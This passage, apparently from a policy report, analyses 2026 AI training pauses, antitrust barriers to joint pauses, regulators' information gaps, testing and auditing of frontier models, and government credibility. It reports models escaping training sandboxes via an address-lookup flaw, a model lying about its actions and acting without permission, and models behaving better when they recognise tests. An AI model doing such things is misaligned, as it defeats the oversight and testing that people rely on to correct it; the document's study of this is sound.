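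OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold. Many other Astra workloads also remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, but some that met the new standards continued. OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays". Monitoring also added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered, a continuing expense that a less careful rival could avoid.

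A second pause lasted 11 days. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that experimental models had exploited a flaw in the system for looking up internet addresses to reach outside services, and that training resumed on 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October and said it had tightened security and barred internet access.

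During that pause, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, as Ray (2026) reported on 28 September in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the company did so because the model was dishonest about what it had done, and pressed on with tasks without asking permission, more often than its predecessor.

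Anthropic was less consistent. In mid-August it said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents it had reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

These pauses show that a developer can slow down without a law or an agreement with its rivals. OpenAI had a written promise to pause and Anthropic no longer did, yet both paused, so the promise may not have made much difference. The incidents probably mattered more, because they exposed the developers to lawsuits and embarrassment. A developer has less reason to stop when the danger falls mostly on other people.

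Developers that rush can also lose staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several senior people responsible for safety or ethics who had recently left OpenAI. In it, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, argued that more researchers would have left without the pause. He also thought market pressure would partly determine how long such efforts last.

#### Shareholders

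Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when they paused, and Anthropic went public in November. Investors could push for or against delay. Suppose an accident would cost a developer's shareholders $100 billion, and a month's delay would cut the chance of it by two percentage points but lose the developer $1 billion in sales. The delay would reduce shareholders' expected losses from an accident by $2 billion. But the next quarterly accounts would include the lost sales and not the benefit of the lower risk.

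The prospect of a share offering did not prevent pauses of a few weeks. It may even have encouraged them, since a company about to sell shares to the public has good reason to avoid another incident. It is still unknown whether Anthropic would accept a pause of several months once it is listed.

### Why developers ask for rules

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a law that made both developers careful would raise each one's payoff from 39 to 51. A developer can therefore sincerely ask for a rule it would not follow alone. Anthropic's framework says the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to judge every frontier developer's safety case.

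The two companies in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, described earlier, have a similar motive, although they are partners, not rivals. In the paper's simplest model, the general-purpose developer raises the safety of its system from zero to x, at a cost of x². The specialist, such as a company building a medical tool, then raises it to y, at a cost of (y − x)². Customers pay more for a safer product, so the product earns revenue of y, which the two companies share.

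With an equal split, each company gets only half of what its safety work earns, so it stops too soon. The developer raises safety to 0.25, and the specialist raises it to 0.5. The figures below follow from the model's formulas if the split stays equal.

| Legal minimum | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
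| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the specialist must meet a minimum safety level of 0.49, just below the 0.5 the product already reaches, the developer leaves all the safety work to the specialist. Final safety then falls slightly, and the specialist loses almost all its profit. A minimum of 0.38 reduces safety more, by about a quarter.

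In the full model, the companies negotiate the revenue split after learning the rule, which prevents some of this harm. At 0.38, giving the developer just under 48 per cent of the revenue removes its reason to cut back, but at 0.49 safety still falls. The paper proves that for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on the specialist alone will lower safety.

Rules on both the developer and the specialist can double the product's safety and raise each company's profit from 0.19 to 0.25. An informal promise could not achieve this, because once the developer has done its part, the specialist earns more by doing less than it promised. The law makes the specialist's promise believable. A contract might too, but only if a court could measure safety well enough to enforce it.

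The result depends on customers paying for safety. They will pay for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but probably not much for a lower chance that a stranger uses the same model to make a weapon. For risks like that, a developer's main commercial reason to want a law is that it would also bind competitors.

Developers' lobbying only partly matches their public support for regulation. The paper lists California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest models, among proposals that big technology companies had in some cases welcomed. But OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic gave it qualified support only after legislators had weakened it. The governor vetoed the bill. A company can favour regulation in general and still oppose each bill for its own reasons, so support for a specific text, with its costs and dates, is better evidence of the company's position than a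 speech.

### Antitrust law

In the United States, it could be illegal for developers to sign a contract to stop together, even if they would all be better off. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds regardless of the justification, usually including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause risks falling into this category because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

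The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others. The others then pause work on similar models until someone has investigated and reduced the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract among the companies carries the most risk. If each company instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

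Penalties, inspections and a duty to notify rivals would all make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. A loose understanding may be lawful, but the race game shows that it would collapse in a prisoner's dilemma.

Arguing that the pause protects the public might not help developers in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense as "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risk. But a company that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused, and even winning could take years.

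No court has ruled on a joint AI pause, so it is uncertain how much antitrust law deters developers. They do cooperate in other ways. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes an information-sharing arrangement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, but only ones already on the market. Anthropic has asked regulators to say what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. The legal risk may also be a convenient excuse for companies that don't want to stop, and clearer rules would remove that excuse.

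#### Possible remedies

Antitrust officials could remove some of the uncertainty without a new law. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. The two agencies had opened a public inquiry on the subject by June 2026. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it says how it would treat a specific proposal. Neither new guidelines nor a business review would stop a state attorney general or a private company from suing.

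Congress could give firmer protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that joint research is judged under the more lenient rule of reason, and it can limit damages to actual harm. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead proposes adding a narrow, time-limited exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger. A 2015 law already exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cybersecurity threats. A similar exemption for AI would let developers warn each other about a dangerous capability, though it would not by itself let them agree to stop.

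A law requiring every developer to stop at a certain level of capability would largely avoid the problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

The White House could also bring the companies together, as it did for the accord, but its involvement wouldn't make an agreement lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' approval did not protect oil companies that had fixed prices, because Congress had not authorised the arrangement. It would be legally safer for an official who wanted a pause to ask each company separately. Each company could then decide independently but would still have to guess what its rivals would do.

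### Foreign rivals

Developers and officials often say that American restraint is pointless because Chinese companies would carry on. This is a good argument against a long pause by one country, but a weak one against most of the measures discussed here.

Much of the danger comes from a developer's own models. When OpenAI secured its test environments, it made its models less likely to break into other companies' systems, regardless of what Chinese developers did. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 19 per cent. If the American developer eliminates its own risk, the total falls to 10 per cent. Its caution would cancel that benefit only if it raised the Chinese developer's risk to 19 per cent. That could happen if a closer race made both more reckless, but anyone who calls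 restraint pointless has to show that the effect is that large.

A short delay also does not necessarily give up the lead. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total and stopped only part of its work. If its closest foreign rival were four months behind and continued at full speed, the pauses would have used up at most about a fifth of that lead. A year's pause would have used up all of it, and Anthropic's concern about letting the least careful developers catch up is reasonable for a pause that long.

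The closest competitors in the events of 2026 were all American. Anthropic and OpenAI were watching each other, along with Google, Meta and xAI, and the US government has authority over these companies. A rule or agreement covering all five would remove much of the pressure to rush, even if no Chinese company joined.

A Chinese developer can make the same argument about the Americans. If both sides act on it, they end up in the table cell where each earns 39. The argument explains why the race continues, but it doesn't show that either side would refuse to stop if it could verify that the other had stopped. Anthropic's conditions for a pause include that developers in several countries stop and that each can verify the others have stopped.

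## What regulators do not know when they bargain

A developer runs the models, pays for the safeguards and keeps the records, so it usually knows more than the officials it negotiates with. Economists call this asymmetric information. Officials may not know what a safeguard would cost the developer, how dangerous its model is, or whether it is keeping a promise it has already made. If they don't know the cost, the two sides can fail to reach a deal that both would have liked. Not knowing about the danger or the developer's conduct does more harm after signing, because officials can't tell whether the deal is working.

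### What a safeguard costs the developer

Suppose a safeguard is worth $60 million to the regulator and is equally likely to cost the developer $20 million or $50 million. Only the developer knows which. The regulator makes one offer of compensation, perhaps a subsidy or relief from some other rule, and the developer accepts or refuses.

| Offer ($ million) | If the cost is 20 | If the cost is 50 | Regulator's average gain |
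|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Developer accepts and gains 30 | Developer accepts and gains nothing | 10 |
| 20 | Developer accepts and gains nothing | Developer refuses | 20 |

An offer of 50 always succeeds but leaves the regulator with 10. An offer of 20 succeeds half the time and leaves the regulator with 40 when it does, for an average gain of 20. The regulator therefore offers 20. When the real cost is 50, the talks fail, although the safeguard is worth 10 more than it costs.

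The regulator would do better to offer 50 only if it thought the chance of a low cost was below one in four. A high-cost developer can tell officials that its costs are high, but a low-cost developer would say the same, because it gains 30 if they believe it. Officials therefore have reason to discount every complaint about cost, including the true ones.

In this example the regulator could always get a deal by paying 50. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983, covers a harder case, in which the developer doesn't know what the safeguard is worth to the regulator either, and it may be worth less than it costs. No bargaining procedure can then guarantee a deal whenever one would benefit both sides, unless an outsider subsidises the bargain or one side has to take part at an expected loss. This holds even with mediation, repeated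 offers or more skilled negotiators. The proof assumes that the developer's cost and the regulator's value can each fall anywhere within a range, that the two ranges overlap, and that knowing one figure doesn't help predict the other.

How much the two sides lose depends on the safeguard's likely value and cost. Suppose each can be anything from 0 to 100, with every figure equally likely. A deal would then be worthwhile half the time, but even the best procedure produces one only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, which happens about 28 per cent of the time. The lost deals are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still get about 84 per cent of the possible gains. The theorem is therefore a good explanation of why marginal safeguards drop out of agreements, but a poor one of why a government would fail to get a safeguard worth many times its cost.

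Officials can learn something about costs by comparing developers. If one company installs a safeguard for 20, a similar company will struggle to claim that it costs 50. Comparison works best when the government negotiates with each developer separately. When companies circulate a draft among themselves first, as they did before the September accord, officials see only the terms that all of them would accept.

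### How dangerous a model is

Pollution from a power station is comparatively easy to measure. An instrument in the chimney samples the gas continuously, and the concentration of sulphur dioxide multiplied by the flow of gas gives the amount emitted. Inspectors can check the instrument by feeding it gas of a known concentration, without having to understand how the plant works.

No such instrument exists for AI. Testers can only observe what a model does in the situations they think of. They might ask it for help with a pathogen, or give it a practice network to break into. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have been tested with the wrong instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. People who use the model for months after its release may succeed where the testers failed.

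#### The testing agreements

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the government. Its first agreements, announced in August 2024, were with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with three more companies: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The British AI Security Institute also announced agreements that week, according to *Governments Want Access Before AI Launches*, a blog post by the compliance company Captain Compliance.

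The new American agreements let the government test models before and after their public release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses to discuss pathogens, testers learn little about what information it could provide, and somebody may later find a way around the refusal. But developers can choose not to supply these versions, and testers who get only the version with its safeguards in place can easily underestimate what the model can do.

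A developer can refuse to sign, and Meta was not among the five companies that signed. The tests are also not a licence, at least officially. The White House said in July that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release of OpenAI's latest model.

The American and British institutes have published some results, including joint reports in late 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. However, an institute that depends on a developer's goodwill has reason to be careful about what it publishes, because a developer that dislikes a report can send the next model later or with less access. Testers with the legal power to demand a model would not have this worry.

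CAISI is also short of money. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reported in July 2026 that its operating budget was $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under Trump's AI action plan. The estimate covers all those tasks, so it doesn't measure the shortfall for testing alone. Even if CAISI spent its whole budget on testing the five companies' models, it would have $3 million a year for each company. Recruitment may be a constraint too. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that less than 1 per cent of people with AI doctorates go into government.

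*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models thoroughly. It reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, some officials bargain with much better information than CAISI's budget suggests. But the NSA works in secret, so most legislators and state officials writing AI bills probably can't use what it has learned.

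#### Models that recognise a test

Researchers have found that models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, and that they misbehave less when they recognize a test. Some models mention in their written reasoning that the situation looks like a test, and developers were still reporting this of new models in 2026. Tests often contain giveaways, such as an invented company whose files include an easy opportunity to misbehave.

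Suppose a model misbehaves in one ordinary task out of a hundred, but recognises four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would then see misbehaviour in only one test out of 500 on average. They would have a 55 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong in 300 tests, compared with 5 per cent if the model couldn't recognise tests. A clean result is therefore much weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model can recognise tests.

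Pollution control has had a similar problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas a model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the developer intending it. The developer may then know no more than the regulator, so its honesty in negotiations would not help. The equivalent of the road test is to monitor models in real use, including use inside the company, for which only the developer has records.

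#### Training compute as a substitute

Dangerous abilities are hard to measure, so lawmakers have instead used training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and measuring it requires no judgement about what counts as dangerous.

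Training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published some of the company's internal data on model training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The largest models may have used more.

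A fixed compute threshold gets looser every year without anybody amending the law, partly because training methods improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a model just under the threshold can do what would once have taken eight times as much compute. Developers also improve models after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most governments were basing their rules on the scale of pretraining just as companies turned to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

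Developers keep their training compute figures secret for competitive reasons, and outsiders had generally guessed too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated that relying on the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to newly cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', because Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently. Officials have more reason to believe a developer when its information leads to a stricter rule for itself.

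OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on a different measure, pretraining loss, which scores how badly a model predicts text. Developers would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. But pretraining loss does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data, so comparisons between them are rough.

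A developer could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that an extremely capable model built never to use the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing. Kaplan worries that limiting pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitoring, and AI's current share of the work of building new systems. These measures are closer to what governments care about, but they are subject to all the difficulties of testing.

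### Whether the developer keeps its promise

Glachant's model of agreements that no court enforces assumes that the regulator notices every breach. If the regulator notices only some, the threat of punishment shrinks in proportion. In the earlier case, lobbying weakens the law to 0.64 and the developer has a discount factor of 0.81. The developer will then keep a promise to abate up to 0.72 if detection is certain, 0.51 if the regulator would notice half of all breaches, and 0.36 if it would notice a quarter. The agreement does better than the law only if the regulator would notice at least about four breaches in five.

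This comparison makes the law look better than it is, because it assumes that everyone obeys it. Poor detection would weaken a statute too, but a statute can give inspectors the right to enter and see the records, while an agreement gives them only the access the developer accepted.

#### Terms without a definition

Officials can't detect a breach if nobody has settled what would count as one. In the summer of 2026, the government and developers had no common scale for rating how severe a jailbreak was (a jailbreak is a trick that gets past a model's safeguards). One person familiar with the matter told Axios that such a scale might have prevented the government's export controls on Anthropic (covered in the next section).

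A promise to slow down raises the same difficulty. A developer might agree to do less research on capabilities, but an engineer who trains a model to find flaws in software could be improving its skill at attack, defence, or both. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing work and publish how much goes to capabilities research. A separate supplement addresses how to distinguish capabilities research from other research, since a company that can choose its own definition can claim to slow down without doing so.

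#### Auditors whom the developer pays

Under the September accord, each company hires the auditor that will judge its controls. An auditor that reports bad news may lose the client, so it has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be.

The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to randomly assign auditors to some of the factories, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund, and have other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

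Those auditors measured smoke and waste water, so a second team could show that a reading was false. AI auditors make more judgements that honest people could dispute, which makes leniency harder to catch. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of auditors, and few organisations can do the work. A central fund would still be possible, as would a rule stopping a company from dismissing an auditor after a bad report.

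Independence also depends on what an auditor may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is among the most thorough outside examinations of a frontier developer so far. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access and set out to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

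METR could freely publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which it described as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible reason in a close race, and the removals may all have been justified, but readers can't check without seeing the removed evidence. A government could examine such evidence in confidence if it had staff who could interpret it.

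#### Warnings that come out late

Tests and audits miss some of the most useful facts about a developer. OpenAI admitted on 26 August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent July's intrusion at Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Staff had raised concerns earlier and the company had ignored them, but those concerns became public only a month after the admission, on the day of the accord.

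Those concerns affect what a government should ask for. If a developer's staff failed to see a danger, better tests may help. If they saw it and managers did nothing, giving staff a way to report concerns outside the company might work better. Officials who drafted terms over the summer without knowing about the warnings could easily have chosen the wrong remedy. Laws that require developers to report incidents would not fully solve this, since an ignored warning does not count as an incident until something goes wrong.

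### The cryptography findings of 2026

A case from late 2026 shows how much a government can depend on developers for information. It concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online banking and private messages secure.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes two attacks that researchers found using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. One seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other is a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little reason for secrecy.

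The later findings were more serious. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the research.

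The New York Times had reported on 3 December that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to stop cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause and said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had made such a request (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

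In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had "promptly reported" these to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They planned to move their own systems to newer, safer encryption by mid-2027, several years ahead of schedule.

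They did not announce a pause or mention a request for one. They defended the research, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. This reads like an answer to the reported request. If the NSA did ask for a pause, it seems to have got the secrecy it wanted but perhaps not the pause itself.

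Outsiders can't test much of this, including whether the companies acted "promptly", because the companies said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. The secrecy is reasonable, since those details could help an attacker. A pause would be just as hard to verify, even for the NSA, because the companies found the weaknesses while testing what new models could do. A model that is generally good at mathematics may find more of them even when nobody has set out to do cryptography.

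### Repeated dealing and disclosure

Defenders of agreements can reply that these gaps narrow with time, because governments and developers deal with each other repeatedly, and a company that lies about one model will have a harder time persuading officials about the next. The cryptography case supports them. The companies reported their findings, the government issued a public warning on 2 December, and users got time to change their encryption, all without a court order or a public dispute.

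In that case, however, both sides wanted much the same thing. The developers' own systems rely on the weak encryption, and a surprise attack traced to their models would have been a disaster for them. Developers have much less reason to volunteer information that would delay a product. The case is therefore good evidence that they will disclose dangers that also threaten them, but weaker evidence that they will disclose other information.

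Repeated bargaining can also make a developer more secretive about its costs. If the two sides will bargain next year over a safeguard similar to the one that costs either 20 or 50, a low-cost developer that accepts 20 now reveals its cost and can expect only 20 again. If refusing would convince the regulator to offer 50 next year, the refusal is worth 30 a year from now, or 24 today at a discount factor of 0.8. The developer would then hold out for at least 44, which is its cost of 20 plus the 24 it could gain by refusing. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It is strongest when the developer cares a lot about the future, which is also when it is most likely to keep its promises.

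Disclosure helps show how dangerous a model is and whether its developer is keeping its word. The two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, both published more in late 2026 than they had before. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledged that the company's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of it, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its own risk assessors have, and to let them report incidents.

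A company that discloses voluntarily can stop when the figures become embarrassing. A duty to disclose would prevent that, but officials would still have to check the figures. Dean and Larsen think that simple logs of computing work would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel their work. With additional checks, they argue, the error could be kept to about 6 per cent. In their illustration, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research, compared with 20 per cent at a company that is, so an error of that size would not hide the difference.

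Even complete access leaves some questions open. Much of the evidence that METR saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A regulator in the same position would know everything the developer knew but could still disagree with it about how much safety to bargain for.

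## Why governments have trouble keeping their side of a deal

Even a fully informed regulator would have to offer a developer something in return for concessions. Developers mostly want assurance that no stricter law will follow, a quick decision on their next model, or one set of rules instead of many, and no single official can guarantee any of these.

Economists call the general problem time inconsistency. A promise that is worth making today may not be worth keeping later, and the other side can see this in advance. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who analysed the problem in 1977, used patents as one example. A government wants inventors to count on patent protection, but once somebody has invented a drug, cancelling the patent would make the drug cheaper. Similarly, once a developer has installed its safeguards, the government has what it bargained for and may be tempted to ask for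 more.

A developer will agree to less if it doubts the government's promise. In the earlier example, a law would cost the developer $60 million and has a five in six chance of passing, so the developer would spend up to $50 million on an agreement that ruled the law out. If the law still has a one in three chance of passing after the agreement is signed, the developer will spend no more than $30 million. That limit would rise to $45 million if the later law gave the developer full credit for safeguards already in place, but only the legislature can promise that credit.

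### Who can undo a promise

A new president can revoke an executive order on the first day in office. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. These included tests of whether users could trick a model past its safeguards. According to Axios, Republicans and the industry considered this an overreach, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. This freed developers from the reporting requirement, but any developer that had accepted it because its rivals had to report too could no longer count on them to do so.

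Policy can also shift within one presidency. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, traces federal policy from the 2023 order to a June 2026 voluntary scheme for examining new models. Koonin finds a coherent preference for light regulation under Trump, but notes that senior economic advisers had argued for releasing frontier models only after they were shown to be safe.

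Departments of the same government have different aims. A defence department may want to use a model without restrictions, while a security agency may want to keep it from foreigners and a commerce department may want American companies to sell it abroad. Each has powers under its own statutes, so a promise from one doesn't stop another from acting.

Congress and the states can pass laws regardless of what the White House has promised, as described in the section on the September accord. Developers also disagree about what they want from lawmakers. OpenAI wants federal rules to replace state ones, while Anthropic opposes this unless the federal law is at least as strong as the state laws, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

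Finally, a court may decide that an agency had no power to make the offer. This risk grew in 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

Courts can sometimes make the government pay for a broken promise. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by allowing them favourable accounting. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Congress remained free to change the law, but the banks had a claim because they had contracts, and AI developers have no similar contracts with the White House.

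### Project XL

In March 1995, the Clinton administration began Project XL (for "excellence and leadership"), which tested how far an agency could go in promising flexibility. A firm could ask the Environmental Protection Agency to replace some of the rules at a site with the firm's own plan, provided the plan produced better environmental results than the rules would have. The agency wanted 50 such projects.

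The chipmaker Intel wanted to change its manufacturing process in Arizona without waiting for a new permit each time, and it accepted a cap on the plant's total air pollution in return. The drug company Merck offered to switch a Virginia plant from coal to natural gas in exchange for similar freedom. The EPA chose both projects in November 1995. Intel's agreement took about another year, and Merck's took about two.

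Congress had given the EPA no general power to waive pollution statutes. The agency could write a special rule for a site or decline to enforce an ordinary one, but American pollution laws also let private citizens sue a plant that breaks them. A neighbour or an environmental group could therefore sue a firm for doing something its XL agreement allowed. Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill in 1997 to give such projects a firmer legal basis, but it did not pass.

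Government bodies also disagreed with one another. Minnesota's pollution agency supported a plan for a 3M factory, but the EPA wanted a stronger guarantee that it would produce better results than the existing rules. The talks collapsed in 1996.

Allen Blackman and Janice Mazurek, of the research institute Resources for the Future, surveyed 11 of the projects and found that reaching an agreement cost each firm an average of more than $450,000. Most of that came from dealing with the EPA, though many people had blamed the talks with residents and environmental groups. Complex proposals cost the most, so the programme discouraged the inventive ideas it was meant to attract.

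The EPA reached its target of about 50 agreements by the end of Clinton's presidency, but the next administration soon stopped taking proposals. So the legal risk did not make agreements impossible, but it probably kept them small. For a frontier developer, a year's wait would matter much more than a $450,000 bill, because the model under discussion could be replaced before the wait was over.

### Negotiated rulemaking

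In negotiated rulemaking, an agency negotiates the text of a binding rule in a committee with firms, environmental groups, state officials and others. It then publishes the agreed draft for comment in the usual way. Congress endorsed the method in 1990. Supporters expected it to save time and prevent lawsuits, since people who had helped write a rule would have little reason to challenge it.

Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar, tested these claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997) by comparing the EPA's negotiated rules with EPA rules in general.

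| | Negotiated EPA rules | EPA rules in general |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to complete | 2.8 years | 3.0 years |
| Share challenged in court | 50% (6 of 12) | 26% of significant rules |

Six challenges among only 12 negotiated rules are weak evidence that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each rule had the ordinary 26 per cent chance of being challenged, six or more challenges would occur about 6 per cent of the time. They are much stronger evidence against the supporters' hope that negotiation would reduce lawsuits. If negotiation had halved the risk, that many challenges would occur only about 0.2 per cent of the time. But agencies choose which rules to negotiate, and the ones they choose may be unusually contentious or unusually easy.

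Philip Harter, who had helped develop the method, replied in 2000 that Coglianese had counted rules on which the agency did not follow the committee's consensus. Harter also thought that many of the lawsuits were minor and that a fairer measure of duration would show that the method did save time. Coglianese defended the original findings the next year. The cases Harter wanted to leave out are among the most important for a firm deciding whether to bargain, because they include those in which officials departed from the deal.

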